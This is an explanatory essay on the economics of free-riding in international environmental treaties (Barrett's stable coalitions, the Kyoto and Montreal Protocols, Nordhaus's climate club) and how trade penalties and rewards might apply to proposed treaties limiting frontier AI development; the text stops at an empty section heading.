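# International environmental agreement theory as a model for free-riding in AI treaties

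## Why environmental treaties stay small or weak: Barrett's theory and the Kyoto Protocol

International environmental agreement theory is the branch of economics that studies why countries join, or refuse to join, treaties on shared problems such as climate change, overfishing and ozone depletion. It took shape around 1990 and relies on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Scott Barrett is its best-known author. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, later used it to design a new kind of climate treaty. Writers on AI governance have since taken an interest in the theory because a treaty to restrain dangerous AI development might have the same problem as environmental treaties, which is that a country could stay out and still enjoy whatever safety the members' restraint produced.

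### Public goods and the prisoner's dilemma

A stable climate is a global public good, meaning that it benefits everybody, including those who did nothing to provide it. If Germany burns less coal, Germans bear the cost and every country shares the benefit. Countries can therefore free-ride, which means benefiting from what others do without sharing the cost. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, also describes free-riding across generations, in which people alive now enjoy the consumption that high emissions allow and later generations bear the consequences.

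A government can tax its citizens to pay for a public good, but no world government exists to tax countries. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that participation is voluntary in two senses. No state has to negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty, and a state that does ratify takes on a legal duty that often nobody can force it to perform.

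The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 1.5 and gives it and its neighbour a benefit of 1 each. If both countries cut, each gains 0.5. If only one cuts, it loses 0.5 and its neighbour gains 1. Each country therefore does better by not cutting, whatever the other does, so neither cuts and neither gains anything.

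Barrett limits the theory to problems of roughly this kind. Many other international problems are coordination games, in which every country wants to do what the others are doing, such as using the same technical standard. Agreements on these need little enforcement, and Barrett complains that people too often extrapolate from them to the harder problems.

### Why a treaty stops growing

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied what a treaty can do about a prisoner's dilemma when no outside authority can enforce it. A self-enforcing agreement is a treaty that each country finds it in its own interest to join and obey. Barrett built two models of such treaties and found in both that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little better than no treaty.

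A few years later, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), Barrett set out a linear version of the reasoning that needs very little mathematics. Treaty members jointly choose what is best for them as a group, while each non-member chooses what is best for itself. The outcome is a stable coalition, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country *c* and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If *k* countries cut, each of them gets *k* − *c*, and each of the others gets *k*. The *k* members of a treaty will therefore cut only if *k* is at least *c*. The stable treaty is the smallest one that meets this condition.

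Let *c* be 2.5. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5, a loss, so they would do nothing. Three members would each get 3 − 2.5, or 0.5, so they cut. A fourth country gets 3 by staying out and would get only 4 − 2.5, or 1.5, by joining, so it stays out, as do the other 96. None of the three leaves, because the remaining two would then stop cutting and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. The treaty holds because each member knows the others would stop cutting if it left, since stopping would then be their best choice.

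The three members between them make the world 292.5 better off (three cuts, each worth 100 to the world and costing 2.5). If all 100 countries cut, the gain would be 9,750. The treaty delivers 3% of what is possible. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Cost of cutting (*c*) | Countries that join | World's gain from the treaty | World's gain if all 100 cut | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
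| 2.5 | 3 | 292.5 | 9,750 | 3% |
| 50.5 | 51 | 2,524.5 | 4,950 | 51% |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Membership grows down the table as the value of full cooperation shrinks. When every country in the world joins, full cooperation is worth 50. Barrett's central lesson is that participation is wide when there is little to gain from it, and the international system copes worst where the need is greatest. But small treaties do not necessarily accomplish more than medium-sized ones. The treaty with 51 members achieves far more in absolute terms than the treaty with three.

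Real countries are not identical, and they can cut emissions by a little or a lot. A chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through an early model of Barrett's in which each country chooses how much to cut and the cost rises steeply with the amount. With ten countries, three join. A fourth would earn 5,600 by joining but earns 6,200 by staying out. The treaty raises the world's total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, membership ranges from no countries to all of them, but it is again large only where full cooperation is barely better than no cooperation. This is because one country's departure from a large treaty hurts the others only slightly, so they would reduce their own cuts only slightly in response, which is too little to deter countries from leaving.

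### How much free-riding costs

Nordhaus offers a way to put a number on the damage when no treaty exists at all. Suppose a country produces a fifth of the world's output and so suffers a fifth of the world's climate damage. Acting for itself, it counts only that fifth of the harm done by each tonne of carbon dioxide, and it sets a carbon price at a fifth of the efficient level. A country with 1% of world output sets a price at 1% of that level. Average these efforts, giving each country weight according to its size, and the result is the sum of the squared shares:

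uncoordinated effort ÷ efficient effort = θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²

where each θ is one country's share of world output. Ten equal countries give ten times 0.1², or 10%. For the actual distribution of gross domestic product the figure is about 12%. The formula assumes that countries differ only in size, but Nordhaus's more detailed model of 12 regions gives 11%, so the simplification seems to do little harm.

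Treaties without penalties hardly improve on this. In Nordhaus's version of the problem, ten identical countries form five pairs, and the average carbon price rises from a tenth of the efficient level to a fifth. Nordhaus calls the general tendency of coalitions to be either small or shallow the "small coalition paradox".

### Joining, complying and cutting deeply

A country can undermine a treaty by declining to join, or by joining and then breaking its promises. Customary international law obliges states to keep the treaties they have ratified, and a state that breaks one damages its reputation, but no custom obliges a state to ratify. Most treaties also let a party end its obligations by giving notice and withdrawing.

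Barrett therefore considers participation a harder problem than compliance. A country that cheats can do no worse than behave as it would outside the treaty, so a threat strong enough to stop countries leaving is also strong enough to stop them cheating. But a threat that deters cheating may be too weak to keep countries in the treaty.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, turns this into a three-part test. A climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require substantial cuts in emissions. Meeting any two of these conditions is easy. For example, the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change has almost every country as a party and a perfect record of compliance, but it does not require anyone to reduce emissions.

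Barrett's example of an arrangement that works comes from trade. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida might again be decisive. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the retaliation began. The United States never considered leaving the organisation, because that would have put its access to other countries' markets at risk. A climate treaty has no comparable benefit to withhold unless negotiators build one in. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that the purpose of treaties is to "restructure the underlying game" so that joining and complying are in countries' interest. The book applies the theory to problems from whaling to acid rain and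 gives information on more than three hundred treaties.

### Repeated dealings, side payments and good faith

The most serious objection to this bleak picture is that countries deal with each other repeatedly. Game theorists have long known that patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, with any number of players, by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone cheats. Barrett accepts this result but argues that the threat isn't credible, because diplomats can always reopen the talks.

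Barrett tests a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a country that cheats for a year makes amends by cutting alone for a year while the others stop. In the example of 100 countries with a cost of 2.5, suppose all have been cutting and one cheats. Each of the other 99 gets a benefit of 1 in the year of punishment, or 97.5 if they forgive the cheat and all 100 cut, so they will forgive, and the cheat knows it. With three countries, punishing brings each of the other two 1 and forgiving brings 0.5, so they punish. With four, forgiving brings more than punishing. Full cooperation therefore survives under this strategy among at most three countries, the same number as in the one-off treaty, and Barrett argues that no other credible strategy does better.

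This argument is strong against full cooperation but weaker against partial cooperation, which Barrett admits he says little about in the paper. Later theorists have also found ways for coalitions to grow. In *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the field, Harstad (2024) confirms that at most three countries join in the standard model, and then lets members choose how long their treaty lasts. Short treaties discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has invested can cut emissions cheaply and will face demands to cut more at the next round of talks. Members of a small coalition may still prefer a short treaty, hoping that more countries will join next time. A country considering staying out must then allow for a short treaty and weak investment by all countries, which makes free-riding less attractive and leads more countries to join.

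Attempts at reciprocity have gone poorly in practice. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if the other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the proposal. Before Kyoto, the Europeans offered emissions cuts of 15% on similar terms and settled for 8%.

The countries that gain most from a treaty could pay the others to join, and Barrett agrees that such payments can share out the gains so that every country benefits. But someone has to provide the money, and doing so is itself a contribution to a public good, so a rich country can free-ride on the payments as easily as on cutting emissions. More sophisticated schemes may work better. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes refunds intended to reward countries for cutting emissions and give members no reason to cheat or withdraw, but the scheme still depends on countries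 agreeing to join.

A third doubt comes from the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who observed that states mostly keep their treaties, even though treaties rarely contain sanctions and states rarely use those that exist. This suggests that economists may worry too much about free-riding. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply so well because they promise to do little. Barrett accepted the lawyers' premise, since the stable-coalition model assumes that every member always keeps its word. The treaty in the illustration still has only three members, so a good record of compliance is no evidence that countries have overcome free-riding.

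### The Kyoto Protocol

Governments had tried voluntary targets. A conference in Toronto in 1988 called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged unilaterally to meet that target, but none did. By 2004 global emissions had risen by 32%.

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set individual limits for 38 industrialised and former communist countries. On average they were to bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. They could trade allowances with one another, so that cuts would happen where they were cheapest. Developing countries had no limits. In *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, an article in World Economics, Barrett called the Protocol "an example of how not to construct a treaty". The negotiators had worked out targets and timetables in detail but given little thought to what would make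 countries join.

The Kyoto Protocol did include a minimum participation clause, a rule that obligations begin only when enough countries have joined. At least 55 countries had to ratify, and the industrialised countries among them had to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. In theory, such a clause can keep countries in a treaty if the threshold is set so that losing any one member would release the others from their obligations. Barrett suspects that most of these clauses only help countries to coordinate. Kyoto's clause applied only to the treaty's entry into force, so a country could later leave without releasing the others.

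The United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Its Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 that it would not accept a treaty without commitments from developing countries, so ratification was never likely, as The Foreign Service Journal (2010) recounts. In *Prisoners to me, me, me* (2003), a review of Barrett's book for Times Higher Education, the economist David Pearce judged that refusal was in the country's self-interest, given the cost of cuts at home and the prospect of having to pay developing countries to join later. The refusal fits Barrett's theory but does not prove it, because the senators were also worried about losing industry to countries without limits, which is a different concern from wanting a free ride.

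After the refusal, the Protocol could not reach its second threshold without Russia, and countries demanded more in return for joining. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land before they would ratify. Russia and Ukraine already had allowances far above their needs, because their economies had shrunk after 1990. In 2005 Russia's emissions were almost 29% below its limit and Ukraine's almost 55% below. Critics called these surplus allowances "hot air" because a country could buy them to meet its target without anyone reducing emissions.

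A country can avoid a treaty's penalties for non-compliance by withdrawing, as Canada did. It had promised a 6% cut in emissions, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30% above the target. Rather than buy allowances to cover the gap, its government gave notice in 2011 that it was withdrawing from the protocol. Japan and Russia remained parties but declined new targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020.

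The countries that remained did better than many people expected. Using the final emissions figures, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* that every remaining country with a target had complied. Of the 36 that took part fully, only nine emitted more than their limits, and they made up the difference with allowances and credits. As a group, the parties emitted 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year less than their target.

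Hot air accounts for most of that, at 2.2 billion tonnes. Had the United States and Canada taken part, the surplus would have been another 1 billion tonnes smaller. Shishlov and colleagues correctly stress that neither factor alone would have pushed the group over its limit, but together the two exceed the whole surplus. Anyone who expected the remaining parties to break their promises was wrong. But the finding doesn't contradict Barrett's main argument, since he wrote in 2008 that the trading rules made compliance fairly easy and that buying hot air might leave global emissions no lower than without a treaty.

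An editorial in the journal Climate Policy, publicised by the research network Climate Strategies, gave a more favourable assessment, concluding that the Protocol had a substantial effect on the countries that stayed in it. Emissions in both the European Union and Japan over 2008 to 2012 were at least 20% lower than central projections made after 1997. The financial crisis, which began in the same years and which no forecaster of the late 1990s had allowed for, must explain some of that gap. Still, it would be surprising if none of it came from policies that governments adopted with Kyoto in mind, and those policies are hard to explain with a theory in which treaties change almost nothing.

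### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated limits with pledges that each country writes for itself and the parties review together at intervals. Nearly every country joined. Harstad describes the change as a move from a deep and narrow treaty to a broad and shallow one, and notes that modest demands can attract enough extra members to make up for the loss of depth.

Barrett had described the weakness of broad treaties years earlier. Even when every country joins, they still free-ride by each contributing too little, because they cannot enforce larger contributions. Barrett thought a broad treaty might still be better than a small one for climate change, since cutting emissions costs less in total when more countries share the work.

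Countries can leave the Paris Agreement voluntarily, just as they make their pledges voluntarily. The United States gave notice of its withdrawal on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, as the Agreement's exit clause provides (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). Schonhardt (2026), in *So long, Paris*, reported that the United States was the only country to have quit and that it had now done so twice. The United States has since given notice that it will also leave the 1992 framework convention, effective 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026).

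The Agreement attaches no penalty to any of this and offers little reward for coming back. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reports that many US lawmakers and governors attended the November 2026 climate talks in Turkey, where their government had no official presence. Encouraged by the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections, they promised that the country would rejoin. American membership has so far followed American elections, and the treaty gives a government of either party little material reason to decide differently.

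## How trade penalties change the decision to join: the Montreal Protocol and Nordhaus's climate club

A trade penalty would give countries a reason to join. It is any tariff, ban or export control that a treaty's parties apply to non-parties to discourage them from staying out. Barrett's main example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Nordhaus's climate club would apply a milder penalty to far more goods.

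### The tipping threshold

In the earlier example of 100 countries, cutting pollution costs a country 2.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1, and the treaty stops growing at three members. Now suppose members and non-members stop trading with each other, and a country loses 0.05 for each trading partner it gives up.

A country deciding whether to join looks at how many others, *m*, are already parties. If it joins, it adds one cut, pays 2.5 and loses its trade with the 99 − *m* countries still outside. If it stays out, it loses its trade with the *m* parties.

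joining: (*m* + 1) − 2.5 − 0.05(99 − *m*)

staying out: *m* − 0.05*m*

gain from joining: 0.1*m* − 6.45

| Other countries in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.30 | 2.85 | −6.15 |
| 64 | 60.75 | 60.80 | −0.05 |
| 65 | 61.80 | 61.75 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 97.50 | 94.05 | 3.45 |

The tipping threshold is therefore 65 countries. Once that many have joined, every remaining country gains by joining, and the gain grows with each new member. A treaty with all 100 countries is stable because a country that left would be 3.45 worse off. It also delivers the full gain of 9,750, and no country loses any trade because none is left outside.

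But a treaty of three is stable too. If its members enforced the trade ban, each would gain 0.5 from the cuts and lose 4.85 in trade. They would do better to drop the ban, which leaves the same treaty of three as before. The penalty therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

A minimum participation clause can solve that problem. Suppose the obligations and the ban begin only when 66 countries have ratified. A country that ratifies early risks nothing, because the treaty has no effect until enough others follow, and once they do, the country is better off inside. But if the clause required only 50 countries, the treaty could start with 50 and stop there, because the next country would get 46.05 by joining and 47.5 by staying out.

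The threat must also be credible. If 99 countries are parties and one is not, enforcing the ban lowers the outsider's payoff by 4.95 and each party's by 0.05. The parties might still prefer to avoid that small loss, and an outsider that expects them not to enforce the ban has no reason to join. In Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol, the parties have their own reason to enforce a ban on imports from countries without limits, because it prevents leakage, the movement of polluting production to those countries. Barrett warns that harsher penalties are usually less credible, and countries that consider a treaty unfair may retaliate.

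### The Montreal Protocol

The original treaty, as printed in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. The treaty deterred other parties from doing so less directly, by counting such exports as part of the exporter's own consumption, which it limited. The parties later extended the export ban to all of them, as the amended text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* shows.

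The treaty also provided for a ban on products containing the chemicals and a study of whether to ban goods made with them but not containing them. Experts judged the second ban impracticable, and the parties never adopted it. A non-party could be exempt from all these restrictions if it met the treaty's limits and reported its data, so the penalty targeted countries that continued to use the chemicals rather than those that merely hadn't signed.

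The treaty entered into force on schedule on 1 January 1989. This required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Because of the consumption requirement, the first parties would already make up most of the market, and non-parties would lose access to most of it from the start.

Developing countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. By then they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. On 16 September 2009, the Protocol and its parent convention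 had become the first treaties in UN history to achieve universal ratification, according to *Treaties and Decisions*, an archived page on the ozone treaties.

Most of the differences in this table come from Barrett's comparison of the two protocols:

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Production and consumption of the chemicals | Emissions inside each country |
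| Who has limits | All countries, with a delay for developing ones | Industrialised and former communist countries |
| How long the limits last | Permanently | Five years in the first period |
| Support for developing countries | A fund that pays the costs of complying | Credits for individual projects |
| Entry into force | 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption | 55 countries, including those with 55% of industrialised countries' emissions |
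| Penalty for staying out | Ban on trade in the chemicals and products containing them | None |

The Montreal Protocol limits consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet the limit by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals. Under Kyoto, by contrast, a country can cut its own emissions by importing steel it used to make.

Kyoto did have a penalty for countries that broke their limits. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or decline to take part. Countries also never adopted the amendment that would have made the penalty legally binding.

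### How much did the trade ban matter?

Barrett reports that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. This explanation is hard to test, since the restrictions would also have gone unused if countries had been willing to join without the threat.

The United States had strong reasons to act that were unrelated to trade. Ozone depletion causes deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was cheap by comparison. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) contrasts Ronald Reagan's praise for the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate approved unanimously, with a later president's objection that Kyoto would seriously harm the American economy. A country whose own benefits far exceed its costs has no reason to free-ride. In the 100-country example, this would be a country that could cut for less than 1, and it would cut whatever the others did.

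In a 2026 blog post summarising research on the treaty, Jehn explains that the big chemical producers also backed a phase-out, but only after they had found substitutes, and that DuPont pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell them. There are no such easy substitutes for the activities that cause climate change. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stressed that these activities are much broader than those behind ozone depletion and require a much larger range of measures. Barrett accepts much of this, and describes the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer as "unusually favourable".

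Murdoch and Sandler (1997) went further and argued that the first cuts did not result from cooperation. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, they studied emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals concerned, in the late 1980s. They found that the size of countries' cuts rose almost in line with national income, as their theory predicts when each country acts only for itself. If they are right, the treaty's first targets only required cuts that governments were already prepared to make.

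However, their data may not support this. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, pointed out that much of the emissions data consisted of estimates, which overstated the cuts and seemed to create an artificial link with income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with figures countries had reported to the UN, the pattern did not hold. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the estimates were the information governments had at the time. That is a fair defence of the estimates as a guide to what governments believed, but the reported figures seem better evidence of how much governments cut, which is the question here.

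Other studies also suggest that the treaty made a difference. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, examined countries' decisions to ratify and rejected free-riding as an explanation. This result is consistent with a treaty that becomes more attractive to join as more countries join, but it doesn't show that the trade ban was the reason.

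The import ban took effect only in 1990, so it can explain the cuts of the late 1980s only if governments were preparing for it. It better explains why the remaining countries joined, especially those that imported their CFCs. Once the few producing countries were parties, a country outside the protocol could hardly obtain the chemicals. The small number of producers, often offered as a rival to Barrett's explanation, also made the ban so powerful.

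The fund was probably as important as the trade ban for the largest developing countries. Neither China nor India was on the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's March 1990 list of parties, although the trade ban was already in the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created. By then, both the ban and the promise of money gave countries a reason to join, and nobody can say with confidence whether either alone would have been enough.

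### A common carbon price and a uniform tariff

A climate treaty can't easily copy the Montreal ban, because making almost any traded good involves burning fossil fuels. Nordhaus therefore proposes a penalty that doesn't depend on the product. Members of his climate club adopt a common minimum carbon price, for example $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax, tradable permits or both, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

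Nordhaus argues against basing the tariff on the carbon released in making each product, as many economists would prefer, because such duties would be complicated and would put little pressure on countries to join. Coal-fired power stations, for example, are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect them. A non-member harms other countries through all of its emissions, including those from goods it doesn't export.

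Punishments in environmental treaties usually hurt the countries that carry them out, but a small tariff can benefit a country with a large market. When such a country taxes imports, foreign sellers lower their prices to keep some of their sales, so its consumers bear only part of the tariff while its government keeps all the revenue. The country gains more from a small tariff than it loses through reduced trade, but a high tariff shrinks trade so much that the importer loses as well.

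Nordhaus illustrates the effect on the United States, supposing that all the other high-income countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

| | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect on trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US outside | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| No tariff, US inside | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
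| 4% tariff, US outside | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| 4% tariff, US inside | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |

Without a tariff, joining the climate club would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year, but with a 4% tariff, joining would make it $44.1 billion better off. Much of that gain would come from taxing imports from countries still outside, so it would shrink as the club grew. Even if every other country were a member, the United States would still lose by leaving, because a 2% tariff would cost it $10 billion a year and leaving would save it only $8.2 billion.

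### What the simulations found

Nordhaus then ran a model with 15 regions, each a single country or a group of countries. He tested 44 possible clubs, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100, with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%. In each case the carbon price equalled the assumed worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The computer started with a set of members and picked regions at random to join or leave. It accepted the change if every region that moved was better off, and continued until no group could gain by moving. This test is stricter than Barrett's, which considers only one country moving at a time.

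No region joined the club when the tariff was zero. When Nordhaus started the model with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, that coalition collapsed. With a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation. With a $50 target, a tariff of about 5% secured nearly all of them. With a $100 target, some regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10%. At mid-range tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 club, because so few regions joined it.

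The $100 club fails because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of facing a given tariff stays the same. With every region taking part, a $50 price would cut emissions by 36% and a $100 price by 72%, so the club works well for moderate cuts and badly for deep ones. It improves greatly on Barrett's treaty of three, but wide participation still conflicts with ambition. Nordhaus suggests that going further requires better technology, which would make deep cuts cheaper.

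Canada joined in 88% of the clubs that had a tariff, while South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on carbon, joined in only 45%. Nordhaus would excuse the poorest countries until their incomes rose. Nearly all regions gained in most of the simulations. Many that stayed outside and paid the tariff still gained, because they benefited from the members' emissions cuts.

### Retaliation and trade law

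The model assumes that non-members do not retaliate. Nordhaus's figures suggest that the United States would still prefer to join even if retaliation wiped out its whole $36.7 billion trade gain, since it would then lose $1.2 billion inside the club and $8.6 billion outside. It would prefer to stay out only if retaliation left it with a trade loss of more than $7.4 billion. But the calculation leaves out a harder case, in which the United States stays outside and uses its large market to punish the club.

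Retaliation matters even more when the club is small. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member of a club with a 2% tariff, because it could tax other countries' exports without facing tariffs in return. The club therefore has no tipping threshold to reach. If other countries retaliated, the first member would be in a trade war with the rest of the world. Each dispute would hurt both sides, as in the 100-country example, and joining would again be worthwhile only once the club had enough members.

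Nordhaus also assumes that governments first amend international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Existing law does not permit a tariff on all of a country's goods as a penalty for its climate policy. Members of the World Trade Organization must not discriminate between one another, and this rule can change only if every member agrees, including the countries the tariff is meant to pressure. Getting them to agree would be almost as hard as getting them to join a climate treaty. Club members could go ahead without the amendment, but retaliation would then be likely and lawful.

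Nordhaus acknowledges the danger to the world trading system and presents the club as an extended example rather than a specific proposal. As an example, it is convincing. It shows that a modest penalty in another policy area, trade, can change a country's decision to join, but it does not show that governments could agree to apply that penalty.

### The G7's club and the EU's carbon border charge

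Governments have since adopted the name and part of the mechanism of Nordhaus's climate club, but separately. In 2022 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to set up a Climate Club, which began full operation in December 2023 with 36 members. They work together mainly on reducing emissions from heavy industry. The club has no common carbon price and no tariff on outsiders, so a country loses little by staying out.

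The European Union has a carbon charge at its border but no climate club. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have been liable for a charge on the carbon released in making them, in line with the price that European producers pay. Nordhaus considered this kind of carbon duty too weak. A country that exports few of these goods to Europe can ignore the charge, and one that exports many can send Europe its cleanest products and sell the rest elsewhere.

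The charge does give some governments a reason to act, because the EU deducts any carbon price already paid abroad. A country that taxes its own steelmakers' emissions keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. But it can limit the tax to a few export industries and leave the rest of its economy untaxed. Barrett argued in 2008 that border charges of this kind could prevent leakage and help somewhat with participation, but that free-riding would remain.

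## AI treaty proposals that penalise outsiders or reward members

No treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The United States and China, which lead in building them, have so far agreed mainly to talk, without obliging either country to limit what its companies build. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that, after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with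 AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

Researchers have meanwhile proposed treaties that would, and several of these rely on the kind of penalty that Barrett and Nordhaus studied.

### What members would do and what outsiders would lose

An early proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), would set up an international organisation to certify countries that regulate non-military AI to an agreed standard. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggested a coalition built around the United States and its democratic allies. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis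 and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's researchers think that artificial superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their treaty would have the United States and China lead a halt to its development, possibly for decades.

Chips for Peace and the MIRI draft would deny outsiders AI chips, the specialised processors that supply most of the processing power for training and running AI systems. Trager and colleagues rely mainly on refusing imports from outsiders, and suggest chip controls as an optional addition.

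| | Certified jurisdictions | Chips for Peace | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members must do | Regulate civilian AI to a minimum standard | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members | Stop large training runs, restrict research and accept inspection of AI chips |
| What outsiders lose | Exports of goods that involve AI, and possibly imports of chips | AI chips, and possibly rented computing | AI chips and the machines that make them |
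| What members gain | Trade in AI under common rules, and help with monitoring | Cheap access to AI models, computing capacity or cash | Supervised use of AI chips |
| Who must join first | No set number; a small group could start | The countries that control the chip supply chain | The United States and China |

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Barrett worried that parties might drop trade bans to avoid the cost. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with an outsider would risk losing its own certification and facing the bans itself, so members would have to act together to stop enforcing them. The rule is clever, but someone would still have to decertify a violator that may be the other members' largest customer.

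The import ban would also be hard to apply. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them. Like a solvent used to clean a circuit board, an AI system used to design a car leaves little or no trace in the finished product. As more industries use AI, the ban would also come to cover most of a country's exports. That penalty would be much harsher than the tariffs of a few per cent in Nordhaus's simulations, and countries might doubt that members would impose it.

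O'Keefe's penalty, exclusion from the AI chip supply chain, is simpler because it doesn't require inspecting a country's goods. The United States and its allies can impose it because they contribute more than 90% of the chain's value. They would also reward members, especially poorer ones, but O'Keefe warns that a country might collect its reward and then leave. One way to prevent this is to offer access to AI models over the internet as a reward, since the provider can cut it off at any time.

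But that makes the reward less valuable to the country receiving it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use such rewards, identifies credibility as the main difficulty. A country that gives up its own AI programme needs to believe that the benefits will continue, and advanced AI might make the leading country so powerful that it could break its promises with few consequences. The Montreal Protocol's fund did not have this problem, because protecting the ozone layer did not make any of the donors more powerful.

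Scher and colleagues would demand far more of members. They would ban training a new AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when they chose the limit, took about three times as many. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Members could keep running existing AI systems and could buy chips for that purpose.

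A country with no plans to build frontier AI gives up little by joining and keeps its supply of chips. The incentive is weaker for the countries that matter most, those that want to build superintelligence, because they would not be allowed to use the chips for that. Stricter limits would require members to give up more, as a higher carbon price does in Nordhaus's climate club, and would also make the chips less useful to them.

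The draft sets no minimum number of ratifications. The United States and China would form its first governing council and decide by consensus, and Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly all other states. That is plausible, but they do not work out how many states must join before the rest would gain by joining, which is the tipping threshold in Barrett's theory. The Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force rule, which required a minimum share of world consumption as well as a minimum number of countries, might be a useful model. An AI treaty could take effect once its parties produced nearly all the world's AI chips, so that outsiders would have nowhere else to buy them.

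### Starting without the superpowers

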